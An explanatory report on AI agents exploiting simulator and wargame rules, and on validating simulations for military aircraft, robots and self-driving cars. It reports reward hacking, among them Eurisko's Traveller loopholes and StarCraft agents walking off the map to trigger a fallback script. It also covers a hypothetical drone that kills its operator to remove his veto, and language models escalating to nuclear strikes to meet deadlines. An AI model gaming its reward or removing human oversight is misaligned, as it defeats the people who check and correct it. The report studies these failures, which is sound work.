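Have Remy also tested monitoring algorithms that measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. When the two differed, engineers could recreate the difference in the simulator, correct the agent and send an update to the aircraft within hours. Lockheed Martin has not published how the monitors work or how often they found a mismatch. The Aviationist notes that it is also unclear whether the team did this more than once.

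Monitors of this kind can catch errors in the simulated aircraft by comparing it with the real one. They can't check the missile this way, because it was simulated even in the flight tests. If the missile model turned too slowly, an agent could learn a late, gentle escape that worked in all three simulators and in the real flights over the desert, and the monitors would still show a close match. The Aviationist also points out that real missile evasion involves flares, chaff and radar jamming, while the published accounts of Have Remy describe only manoeuvres.

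## What can an AI's success in a wargame show about war?

The Have Remy flights simulated the missile but used real aircraft in real air, whereas a computer wargame simulates everything, including the enemy's decisions. A win shows that an AI can beat a particular opponent under a particular set of rules, but it shows little about war until someone has identified which rules produced it and checked them against outside evidence.

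### How a wargame keeps score

In a computer wargame, each side has units, such as ships or tank companies, on a map. The rules set how far a unit can move and what happens when it attacks. In many board wargames, players compare the strength of the two forces, roll a die and look up the result in a table, and a computer does much the same with a formula. A victory condition, such as a points total, decides who wins. When engineers train an agent on the game, the victory condition becomes the reward function. The combat rules stand in for physics, and a script or another AI stands in for the enemy commander.

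Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, trained agents in Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Their boards had 100 hexagons, six or nine units a side, and one or two cities. The score was

score = own city points + damage inflicted − enemy city points − damage suffered

Each unit starts with 100 strength points. If it falls below 50, it leaves the game and the opponent scores its remaining points, so destroying a unit earns 100 in all. Owning the only city earns 24 points in each of the game's 40 phases, so holding it for 25 phases earns 600, as much as destroying an entire six-unit force. The designers chose this weighting, and a different one would favour different tactics. A side keeps the city after its units leave, until an enemy enters, so an undefended city earns as many points as a defended one.

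The agents trained on a modified version of this score:

reward = max(points gained − penalty, 0) × (current strength / original strength) + end bonus

The penalty for sending two groups of units to the same area is 25 points. Because of the maximum, a fight that loses 30 points and one that loses 300 both earn zero, although heavier losses also reduce later rewards through the strength ratio. The end bonus is another 25 points. Black and Darken say it discourages units from moving into enemy range on the last turn, but they don't explain why units did this. Perhaps an exposed position does little harm when the game is about to end, whereas in a war the enemy could attack the next day. It is also unclear how the bonus helps, since the printed formula adds it at the end of every game.

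The most successful agent was a hybrid in which a trained policy told groups of three units which area to go to, and a hand-written script controlled how they moved and fought. Against a scripted opponent, it averaged 490 points over five training runs, though individual runs ranged from 13 to 692. The script averaged about −1 against itself, and agents that controlled every unit directly averaged −603. The hybrid had trained against the same scripted opponent, which attacks a randomly chosen unit within range, and the test games reused the random seeds from training. Its scores are therefore good evidence that it can beat that script, but we can infer little from them about how it would do against a person.

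### Ninety-six slow ships

The best-documented early case of an AI winning a wargame by exploiting its rules is Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It altered fleet designs, simulated battles between them and turned the results into rules of thumb for the next designs, all without a neural network. Lenat (1983) describes in *EURISKO* how the program's fleet won the 1981 championship of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. Johnson (1984) adds in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that players had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and that Eurisko had simulated about 10,000 battles.

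Most entrants brought about 20 large, agile ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run an optimisation model of their own and reached almost the same answer. Eurisko began with a similar fleet but ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Lenat gives these approximate numbers for a typical battle:

| Ships remaining | Eurisko | Opponent |
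|---|---|---|
| At the start | 96 | 20 |
| After 1 exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After 2 | 70 | 11 |
| After 4 | 46 | 1 |

In the first exchange, each of the opponent's large ships sank 0.75 ships on average, while each of Eurisko's sank about 0.05. But if each big gun sinks at most one ship per exchange, 20 guns need at least five exchanges to sink 96 ships, even if none of the guns are lost. Eurisko lost half its fleet in such a battle, but the losses did not weaken it in later rounds because the tournament restored the winner's fleet before the next round.

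Other advantages came from details of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of 10, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that ordinary enemy ships could not hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could stay in the front line while the others withdrew for repairs and came back.

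In a companion paper, Lenat describes two more. Fighters normally needed a carrier to bring them to the battle, but Eurisko gave them just enough equipment to travel alone, which they dropped on arrival. The rules also required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as its tenders, and these could trade places instantly with damaged ships at the front.

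The organisers banned repairs and the self-transporting fighters, and slowed the exchange of places. Lenat says these changes created more loopholes than they closed. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet mostly of very fast ships with no armour. According to Lenat, the organisers then told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win, because he reviewed the results about every 12 hours of computing and removed bad rules of thumb. Nearly all the details come from him. Critics who have compared his account with the published rules dispute some of it, including whether the unhittable ship could prevent a defeat.

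Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and that little of its work might apply to real ships. He wanted to win the tournament, so a win in the game was exactly the intended value and the reward gap was zero. The gap would have been large for a navy that built the 1981 fleet. Even within the game, one revision of the rules ended the preference for armour over speed.

### Agents that leave the battlefield

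An agent can also exploit the software around a game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes a researcher's account of early experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the commercial game StarCraft II. The agents learned to walk out of the combat area, which triggered a fallback script that fought for them. Their rewards rose, and the research team thought they were learning to defeat other teams. Anyone who watched a battle could see the loophole, but it could not be detected from the rising reward.

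Human opponents are a harder test for an AI than scripted ones. The US Marine Corps scheduled Mindgame, an online tournament between people and an AI, to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups and use the Command Professional Edition software. The Marine Corps says the AI, from the company Strategy Robot, adapts its strategy during play and does not follow a script.

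Wins against many different people would show that the AI can handle opponents who think and adapt, which Atlatl's results can't show. But those people also have to play by Command's rules. If the rules make a missile too accurate, it will be too accurate for both sides, just as both sides in the AlphaDogfight contest had a gun modeled as a cone.

### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that turned on its own side in simulation. The story has been widely repeated, but there is no evidence that the simulation took place. Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying "we were training it in simulation" to find and attack surface-to-air missiles, with a human operator approving each strike. In his account, the operator sometimes refused permission, but the drone "got its points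 by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. Hamilton said that after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, corrected its account on 2 June 2023. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said in the correction that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, although he still thought the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run any such simulation and said his comments appeared to have been taken out of context and "were meant to be anecdotal" (The Irish Times, 2023).

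The story is therefore a hypothetical example of a badly written reward. A drone could learn this behaviour in simulation only if the program included an operator it could attack, and if the operator's death removed the veto without ending the mission. If a simulator left the operator out, the same faulty reward would produce no attack during training, just as the warehouse simulator produced no broken loads.

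### Why do language models use nuclear weapons?

Much of the recent work uses language models as players. Researchers describe the situation and objectives in text, and the model replies with a decision. They usually don't train these models on the game's score, so the stated objectives partly take the place of a reward function.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, running from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number for scoring, from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. This is the share of games in which each model reached four levels of escalation:

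| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Threat of strategic strikes (850+) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes outcomes the models didn't choose, because the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one to represent accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened this way, after it had chosen options scored at 725 and 950. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

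GPT-5.2 also escalated further and won more often in games with a stated deadline. Its median peak escalation level was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and its win rate was 0% without and 75% with. Two games ended at the deadline with nuclear strikes that counted as knockout victories. A model that takes the victory condition literally has reason to strike on the last turn if that is its only way to avoid losing, whatever would happen to its country afterwards. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the deadlines.

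No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) propose that a game's objectives drive escalation more than any disposition in the model does. They ran three versions of a wargame about a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

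League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results can't settle the matter. Other analysts blame training text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. Payne's results give some support to both explanations. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline, which suggests the behavior came from the game, but Claude's median stayed around 850 with or without one, which suggests it came from the model. The two experiments also differed in format, with Payne's players choosing moves from a menu and League and Dawson's writing their own.

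When players can make free-form moves, an umpire has to decide what happens next, and some games use a language model as the umpire as well as a player. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) warns that model output then determines both what a player attempts and what becomes true in the simulation. An umpire model that rates dramatic escalation as plausible could make it succeed, and critics would have no written combat rule to inspect. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games for planning, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

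### When an exploit is a useful finding

Matlin does support using open-ended wargames to stress-test AI systems that may influence decisions. If a model launches nuclear weapons to meet a deadline in a game, that is worth knowing before anyone asks it for advice, even if the game represents war poorly.

Exploits can also help the people who write the rules. The Traveller organisers learned of faults in their damage, repair and reserve rules that their own optimisation model had missed. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes Gamebreaker, a US military research programme that used commercial games such as StarCraft II and Command: Modern Operations to train AIs to exploit strategic flaws, so an agent that broke the game had succeeded.

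Some exploits may contain an idea about real combat. Eurisko's crew of 101 depended on a rounding rule, so no navy could use it. But its large number of cheap ships depended on the opponent's big guns sinking only one target at a time, and a naval analyst could check whether a real weapon has a similar limit. The wargame can't show whether one does, but it turns a vague preference for many small ships into a testable claim about rates of fire.

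AI also makes it cheap to look for such ideas. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, notes that human games are so expensive that organisers can usually run them only once or twice, whereas AI players can repeat a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions and dice rolls. Organisers can then use the human game to examine the most interesting results. The repeated runs show how much outcomes vary under the game's rules, but mistakes in those rules affect every run.

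### Validation without a second war

The US military has a formal process for deciding when to trust a simulation. In Instruction 5000.61, the US Department of Defense (DoD) (2024) defines three parts:

- Verification is the check that a model matches its developers' description and specifications.
- Validation is the process of determining how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use.
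- Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use.

Traveller's crew rule shows the difference between verification and validation. A program that cut a crew of 370 to 100 would pass verification because it applies the rule as written, but it would fail validation for almost any study of real ships.

The emphasis on a specific use matters for AI. A wargame may be good enough to teach officers how to plan a supply route and still be unsafe for training an agent, because the agent will search for odd situations that no class would reach. The instruction has no separate rule for simulations that train AI, but it does require a statement of the intended use and a record of the model's limitations and risks. An accrediting official could insist that both cover optimisation by an agent.

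Validation also requires comparing the model with a referent, the instruction's term for a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. Test firings can supply one for a missile's range. But nobody can stage a war between major powers several times to see how often each side wins, so analysts have to rely on weaker evidence.

One way to test a wargame's rules is to replay a past war. If the rules cannot produce anything like what happened, there is good reason to doubt them. A successful replay is less informative, because the war had only one outcome and developers can adjust the rules until they reproduce it. A replay also tests the rules only for the choices that real commanders made, while an optimising agent will make others. In Singh's audit of learned simulators, better predictions of recorded motion often coincided with worse walking policies, possibly for a similar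 reason.

Language models add another difficulty when a wargame is based on a historical war, since they have probably read how it ended. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, which simulated the two world wars with language-model agents. If such agents go to war in a simulated 1914, they may be repeating what they read in history books rather than reasoning from the situation.

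Another check is to run the same strategy under rules written by a different team. Traveller's rule changes provided a rough version of this test. Most of Eurisko's general rules of thumb still worked in 1982, including a preference for nearly extreme designs, but many of its best specific designs became illegal or useless. A strategy that fails under the second set of rules probably depended on details of the first, but one that succeeds under both may still depend on an assumption the two teams share, such as an enemy who never surrenders. Comparing several language models in one game, as Payne did, tests how much the result depends on the players but not how much it depends on the rules.

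Experts can also review the rules and the play. Experienced Traveller players jeered at Eurisko's fleets in both years and were wrong about which fleet would win. But Lenat thought most human designers had applied ideas that hold in real life, so their instincts may have been better suited to real ships than to the game. An expert can spot a strange plan, but can't tell from its strangeness alone whether the fault lies in the rules or in the expert's own habits.

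The DoD makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on validating models of foreign forces. Its analysts can compare a simulated missile with intelligence about the real one, but they have much less evidence for checking a model's prediction of what a foreign leader would do in a crisis that has never occurred. Language models may not make up for that lack of evidence. *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that even a model able to mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange people are.

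## How well do simulated results predict real ones?

Roboticists can check a simulator by running the same policy in it and on a real robot, whereas nobody can replay a war to check a wargame. Recent comparisons suggest that a carefully built simulator often ranks robot policies correctly even when it gets their success rates wrong. The ranking is less reliable when only some of the policies were trained in that simulator.

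### Measures of agreement

When a robot either completes a task or fails, the simplest measure of a simulator's accuracy is the difference between simulated and real success rates. This difference matters most for deciding whether a policy is good enough to deploy. For choosing between policies, their ranking matters more, and the best policy will still rank first if the simulator adds 20 percentage points to every success rate.

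To check the order, researchers test several policies both ways and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, and the Spearman correlation is 1 when the two orders match. Neither shows how much a wrong order would cost. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, a 2024 paper, introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) for this purpose. With xᵢ as the real success rate of policy i,

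MMRV = average over i of [ max |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the policies j that the simulator misranks against i ]

A policy that the simulator never misranks counts as zero. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, present a system that builds simulated copies of real tabletop scenes from video. These are the success rates of five policies told to put a banana and an apple on a plate:

| Policy | Real | Simulated |
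|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4% | 20% |
| DreamZero | 8% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 40% | 32% |
| π0.5 | 72% | 80% |

The simulator's ranking differs from the real one only in swapping GR00T N1.6 and DreamZero, whose real success rates are 4 percentage points apart. Each of those two policies contributes 0.04 and the other three contribute zero, so the MMRV is 0.08 / 5 = 0.016. A low MMRV means that any policies the simulator ranks in the wrong order have similar real success rates, but the simulated success rates can still be wrong.

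### Early tests on walking and navigation

In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux used an evolutionary algorithm to find gaits for a small four-legged robot. Over ten runs, the best simulated gait covered 1,294 millimetres in 10 seconds on average, but only 411 on the real robot. Two numbers defined each gait, so they could map the range of possible gaits with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The two maps looked very different, yet many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres on both. The algorithm had instead settled on gaits in a region where the simulator was wrong.

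Their remedy, the transferability approach, learns where to trust the simulator:

1. Evolve a population of gaits in simulation.
2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the real robot, and compare its real path with its simulated one.
3. Use these comparisons to predict how well the simulator will match reality for other gaits, based on their simulated distance, body height and heading.
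4. Search for gaits with both a long simulated distance and a good predicted match.

With only about ten real trials, this approach produced gaits that went about as far on the robot as in simulation, and further on the robot than gaits optimised directly on it with 20 trials. It didn't find the best gait on either map, since it gives up some simulated distance for a closer match between simulation and robot. Learning where to trust a simulator is probably much harder for a policy with millions of adjustable weights.

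In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues examined whether policies that did better in a navigation contest's simulator also did better on a real robot. They scanned a laboratory in 3D and tested nine navigation policies both in the scan and in the room. Under the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

Much of the disagreement came from policies that had learned to exploit collisions. The simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, so a policy could take shortcuts through spaces where no robot would fit. The real robot stopped when it hit a wall. Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the best agreement. With those settings, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also rewards short paths. By that second score, the number of misordered pairs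 fell from nine to five out of 36.

A follow-up, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), adopted these settings and turned sliding off so that agents could not exploit it. The 0.844 correlation is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tuned the settings on the policies they were comparing. It also doesn't measure whether policies trained under the new settings would find a different exploit.

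### Why one simulator overrates policies and another underrates them

The SO-101 is a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120–150. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested five systems on it that had never trained on real data from the set-up. Four were policies trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote code to control the arm and used one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects. Each system attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on the real arm:

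| System | Simulated success | Real success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

Both tests ranked the models in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But some of the differences in the real test are tiny. π0.5 succeeded eight times and MolmoAct2 seven, so the exact match is partly luck. The MMRV is zero, but its 95% confidence interval reaches 0.169.

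Every success rate was higher in simulation than in reality. The simulator and the real arm gave different outcomes in 67 of the 225 paired attempts, and 57 of these succeeded in simulation but failed in reality. Hickok attributes many of the failures to a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality than in simulation. The real robot knocked it out of place more easily, and moving the bin by more than half an inch counts as a failure. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

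The bin can't explain the whole gap. The systems had 47 fewer successes on the real arm than in simulation, and the tasks that used the bin account for 24 of these. Unfamiliar surroundings may explain some of the rest. The simulated trials used the set-up's standard appearance, which was part of the training data, while the real arm worked in a room that none of the policies had seen.

*SimFoundry* shows the opposite error on two of its tasks. The three policies tested on these had learned from 50 real demonstrations per task:

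| Policy | Stacking dishes: real | Stacking dishes: simulated | Storing a marker: real | Storing a marker: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

Ranawaka and colleagues explain that small errors in a reconstructed scene can put a policy in situations unlike its training data, where it fails. Long tasks give this more chances to happen. To store the marker, the robot must open a drawer, put the marker inside and close the drawer. When the simulated runs started with the drawer already open, the three success rates rose from 4% to 52%, from 20% to 76% and from 0% to 36%, so opening the simulated drawer was probably the main obstacle.

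Together, the two studies suggest that a policy tends to score better in the kind of environment where it trained. If so, the difference between simulated and real success rates reflects the policy's unfamiliarity with one environment as well as the simulator's errors. On *SimFoundry*'s four easier tasks, which used existing policies without further training, simulated success rates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

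The simulation still ranked the policies largely correctly. The MMRV was zero for both stacking and storing, and the Pearson correlation averaged 0.911 over all seven tasks. But with only three policies, normally distributed simulated and real scores would give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven even if they were unrelated.

Other simulators vary widely in how well they predict real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real trials, but its results for opening and closing things are less certain. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran their own policies in PolaRiS, an earlier simulator, the average correlation was more than 0.59 lower than in *SimFoundry*, and it was negative for putting a cup in a bowl. However, they built the PolaRiS scenes themselves, and PolaRiS's developers recommend giving policies a little extra training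 in the simulator before testing them. Hickok also cites a new test of SIMPLER, the simulator for which researchers devised the MMRV. SIMPLER's ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with the ranking from 1,115 real runs.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A team that needs an actual success rate can use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The team draws test conditions at random, runs them all in simulation and repeats a random few on the robot. Each real trial is then paired with a simulated one that has the same object in the same place. With Yᵢ as the real score in pair i and fᵢ as the simulated score,

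estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the pairs

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired runs, it succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 60% of the time on the robot. The estimate is

0.80 + (0.60 − 0.80) = 0.60

The real trials alone would also have given 60%. The 1,000 simulated runs change the estimate when the 50 paired conditions are easier or harder than usual. If the policy had succeeded in 84% of the paired runs in simulation, those conditions would probably be a little easy, and the estimate would fall to 0.80 + (0.60 − 0.84) = 0.56.

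The uncertainty depends mainly on how consistently the simulator errs. For n pairs and N separate simulated runs,

variance of the estimate ≈ (variance of f) / N + (variance of Y − f) / n

With N at 1,000, the first term is negligible. The second is small if the simulator and the robot tend to succeed in the same conditions. In the example, simulated successes that fail on the robot must outnumber the opposite case by ten, but several combinations fit:

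| 50 paired runs | Simulated success, real failure | Simulated failure, real success | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every simulated failure also fails on the robot | 10 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Simulated and real outcomes are unrelated | 16 | 6 | 9.0 |
| Real trials only, ignoring the simulator | – | – | 6.9 |

The top row is the best possible case, where the estimate is as precise as one from about 71 real trials. Unlimited simulation would raise this only to 75, because the 50 pairs limit the precision. If simulated and real outcomes are unrelated, using the simulator makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it. Weng and a co-author treat the problem as a series of bets and similarly prove that their estimator beats the plain average of real trials when the simulators have some predictive value.

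Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that picked up and placed toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs of simulated and real trials and intervals that remain valid for small samples. For one policy, the paired scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. For another, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers left out one of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. That position had been hard in both simulation and reality, so the simulated results predicted that π0 would struggle there, but they didn't predict which objects it would drop from the other positions.

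The correction removes a constant bias. The researchers had adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy succeeded as often as possible, which may have inflated its simulated scores. Any such inflation would appear in both the large simulated average and the paired one, so it would cancel.

A correction for the gap between simulated and real results may be badly wrong when applied to a different policy. In *SO-101 Bench*, MolmoAct2's success rate was 9 percentage points lower on the real arm than in simulation. Subtracting 9 points from GR00T N1.7's simulated 56% would predict 47%, but its real success rate was 24%. Further training also changes a policy, so a team that keeps training one needs new paired trials in simulation and on the real robot.

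The correction also covers only what the real trials measure, so it would still leave out the warehouse cart's broken loads if the trials counted only deliveries.

### Can a simulator rank policies that trained in it?

The high correlation reported for *SimFoundry* comes from policies that had not trained in its simulated scenes. Good agreement on those policies doesn't show that the simulator will correctly rank policies trained to do well in it. Ranawaka and colleagues also trained versions of π0.5 on simulated demonstrations only and on real ones only, then tested both versions both ways:

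| Task | Simulated score, trained in simulation | Simulated score, trained on real data | Real score, trained in simulation | Real score, trained on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | 88% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Storing a marker | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Throwing away trash | 48% | 4% | 20% | 48% |

On every task, the simulation-trained version scored higher than the other version in simulation but lower on the real robot, although the real difference for stacking is too small to mean much. The results for π0 were similar, except that its two versions tied at zero in simulation on the trash task. The researchers had also used simulated scores to choose which saved version of each simulation-trained policy to test on the robot, which adds some simulation optimisation bias to those scores.

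Adding real demonstrations to π0.5's simulated ones raised its real-world success rate at storing the marker from 20% to 92%. Its success rate in simulation stayed at 60%, so a team that tested only in simulation would have seen no benefit.

Simulated scores can also become uninformative when every policy does well. Ranawaka and colleagues trained four policies for a two-armed robot to throw away trash, varying how many versions of the simulated objects each policy saw. All four succeeded in 97–98% of simulated runs, but in 0%, 9%, 45% and 28% of runs on the real robot. Testing on simulated objects the policies had never seen didn't reveal the problem, since they succeeded on those 94–100% of the time.

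New simulated objects were more useful in another task, placing a pot on a stove. Training on nine extra versions of the pot raised success with unfamiliar pots from 17% to 93% in simulation and from 14% to 64% in reality. Testing on new simulated objects can probably reveal that a policy depends on one object's shape, but not that it depends on a physics error that all the simulated objects share.

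These policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so their training never rewarded them for finding a simulator's errors. Reinforcement learning does reward this, which is how Kadian's robots learned to slide along walls. The driving planners and the ANYmal policies were also trained on a simulated score. The planners' gains reversed when the simulator moved the car differently, and the ANYmal policies almost never fell in a learned simulator but always fell in a conventional one.

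*SO-101 Bench* reports more encouraging results. Its four learned policies, all trained on the same simulated demonstrations with the same computing budget, ranked in the same order on the real arm as in simulation. A simulator may rank such policies well because it gives none of them an advantage, whereas *SimFoundry* compared policies trained in simulation with policies that had never trained there.

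In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) used a simulator throughout development to detect overfitting and find faults. For example, simulated robots often failed to lift objects high enough, which led the team to remove motionless frames from the training data. An evaluator who hadn't seen the simulated results then tested four saved versions of the picking policy on a real robot. The real and simulated success rates agreed closely over 250 real runs and 5,000 simulated ones.

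Cui and colleagues argue that their many randomly generated scenes make overfitting difficult. They also warn that small differences between a simulator and reality can make it hard to improve real performance by raising the simulated score. Their test is fairly mild, because the policies learned from recordings of people using a hand-held gripper and the simulator influenced only the developers' choices.

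Some learned simulators generate video of what a robot's cameras would see after each action. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports that people judging such videos correctly identified the best and worst of eight policies and made only minor errors in ordering the other six. Runway tested only whether the videos predicted the policies' ranking, not their success rates. The top policy was a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on recordings of real robots, so its high rank is no evidence about policies trained inside the video simulator.

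Training a policy inside a simulator could go badly wrong if the simulator shows failed actions succeeding, because the policy would be rewarded for repeating them. Hickok cites research that found released learned simulators often predicted success for attempts that had failed. This error may do little harm when comparing existing policies if it raises all their scores by similar amounts.

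## Would the rules for validating self-driving cars catch these failures?

Carmakers can submit simulated tests as evidence that a self-driving car is safe, so regulators have to decide how far to trust a simulator. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. Under these rules, an assessor would probably notice wrong-way driving or a simulator that leaves out an obvious hazard, but seems less likely to notice that a car has adapted to the simulator used to test it.

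### What the UN adopted

The forum, known as WP.29, voted on the same requirements twice because two international agreements cover different groups of countries. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer with approval in one member country can sell the car in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement doesn't require countries to recognize each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

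The 1958 version is UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), and the 1998 version is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to R185. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules have four main parts. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft, describes them in roughly this way:

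- A safety management system is the set of processes by which a company manages safety from development until long after sale. Auditors inspect it periodically.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is free from unreasonable risk. It might claim that the car gives way to pedestrians in heavy rain, explain why, and cite the tests that support this.
- Validation combines simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulation tools are credible.
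- Monitoring continues after sale. The manufacturer investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and uses them to revise its list of hazards.

The rules don't set a fixed test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. One advantage over a benchmark such as NAVSIM is that engineers have no published score to train a car on. But the manufacturer chooses its own measures and targets, and it could train the car on those.

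Much of what the rules mean in practice will depend on a guidance document that is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest the guidance could be adopted, about two months after R185 is due to take effect. The guidance will explain the requirements and give examples, but it won't add obligations.

### What makes a simulator credible?

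Road tests alone would take too long. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) also puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of kilometres, and adds that a software change can require new evidence.

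A credibility assessment is a check on the simulator, not the car. The assessor needs to know what the tool is for, how its makers compared it with physical tests, what range of conditions they covered and how large the errors were. An invented example shows why the range matters. A simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The real one manages 7.5 on a dry road and 5 on a wet one, but the simulator ignores rain. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration:

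| Test | Simulated stop | Real stop | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 12.1 m | 12.9 m | 0.8 m |
| 100 km/h, dry | 48.2 m | 51.4 m | 3.2 m |
| 100 km/h, wet | 48.2 m | 77.2 m | 28.9 m |

If the engineers compared the two cars only at 50 km/h on dry roads, they could truthfully report an error of less than a metre. The simulator would be credible for parking and slow city traffic but not for a wet motorway. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the UN vote, under which manufacturers would document the scope of each simulation tool and identify its limitations.

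Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways simulation errors can mislead a tester: false confidence, when the simulator misses failures that happen in reality, and false alarms, when it produces failures that don't. False confidence is the bigger worry for a policy trained in the simulator, because training steers the policy towards simulator errors that raise its score.

Researchers haven't yet established how much simulation error is too much for assessors to accept. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Nearly all (94%) reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61 don't necessarily check whether an error in, say, the camera images changes the test result. The review recommends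 running matched tests in simulation and reality, where feasible, and checking whether they lead to the same verdict.

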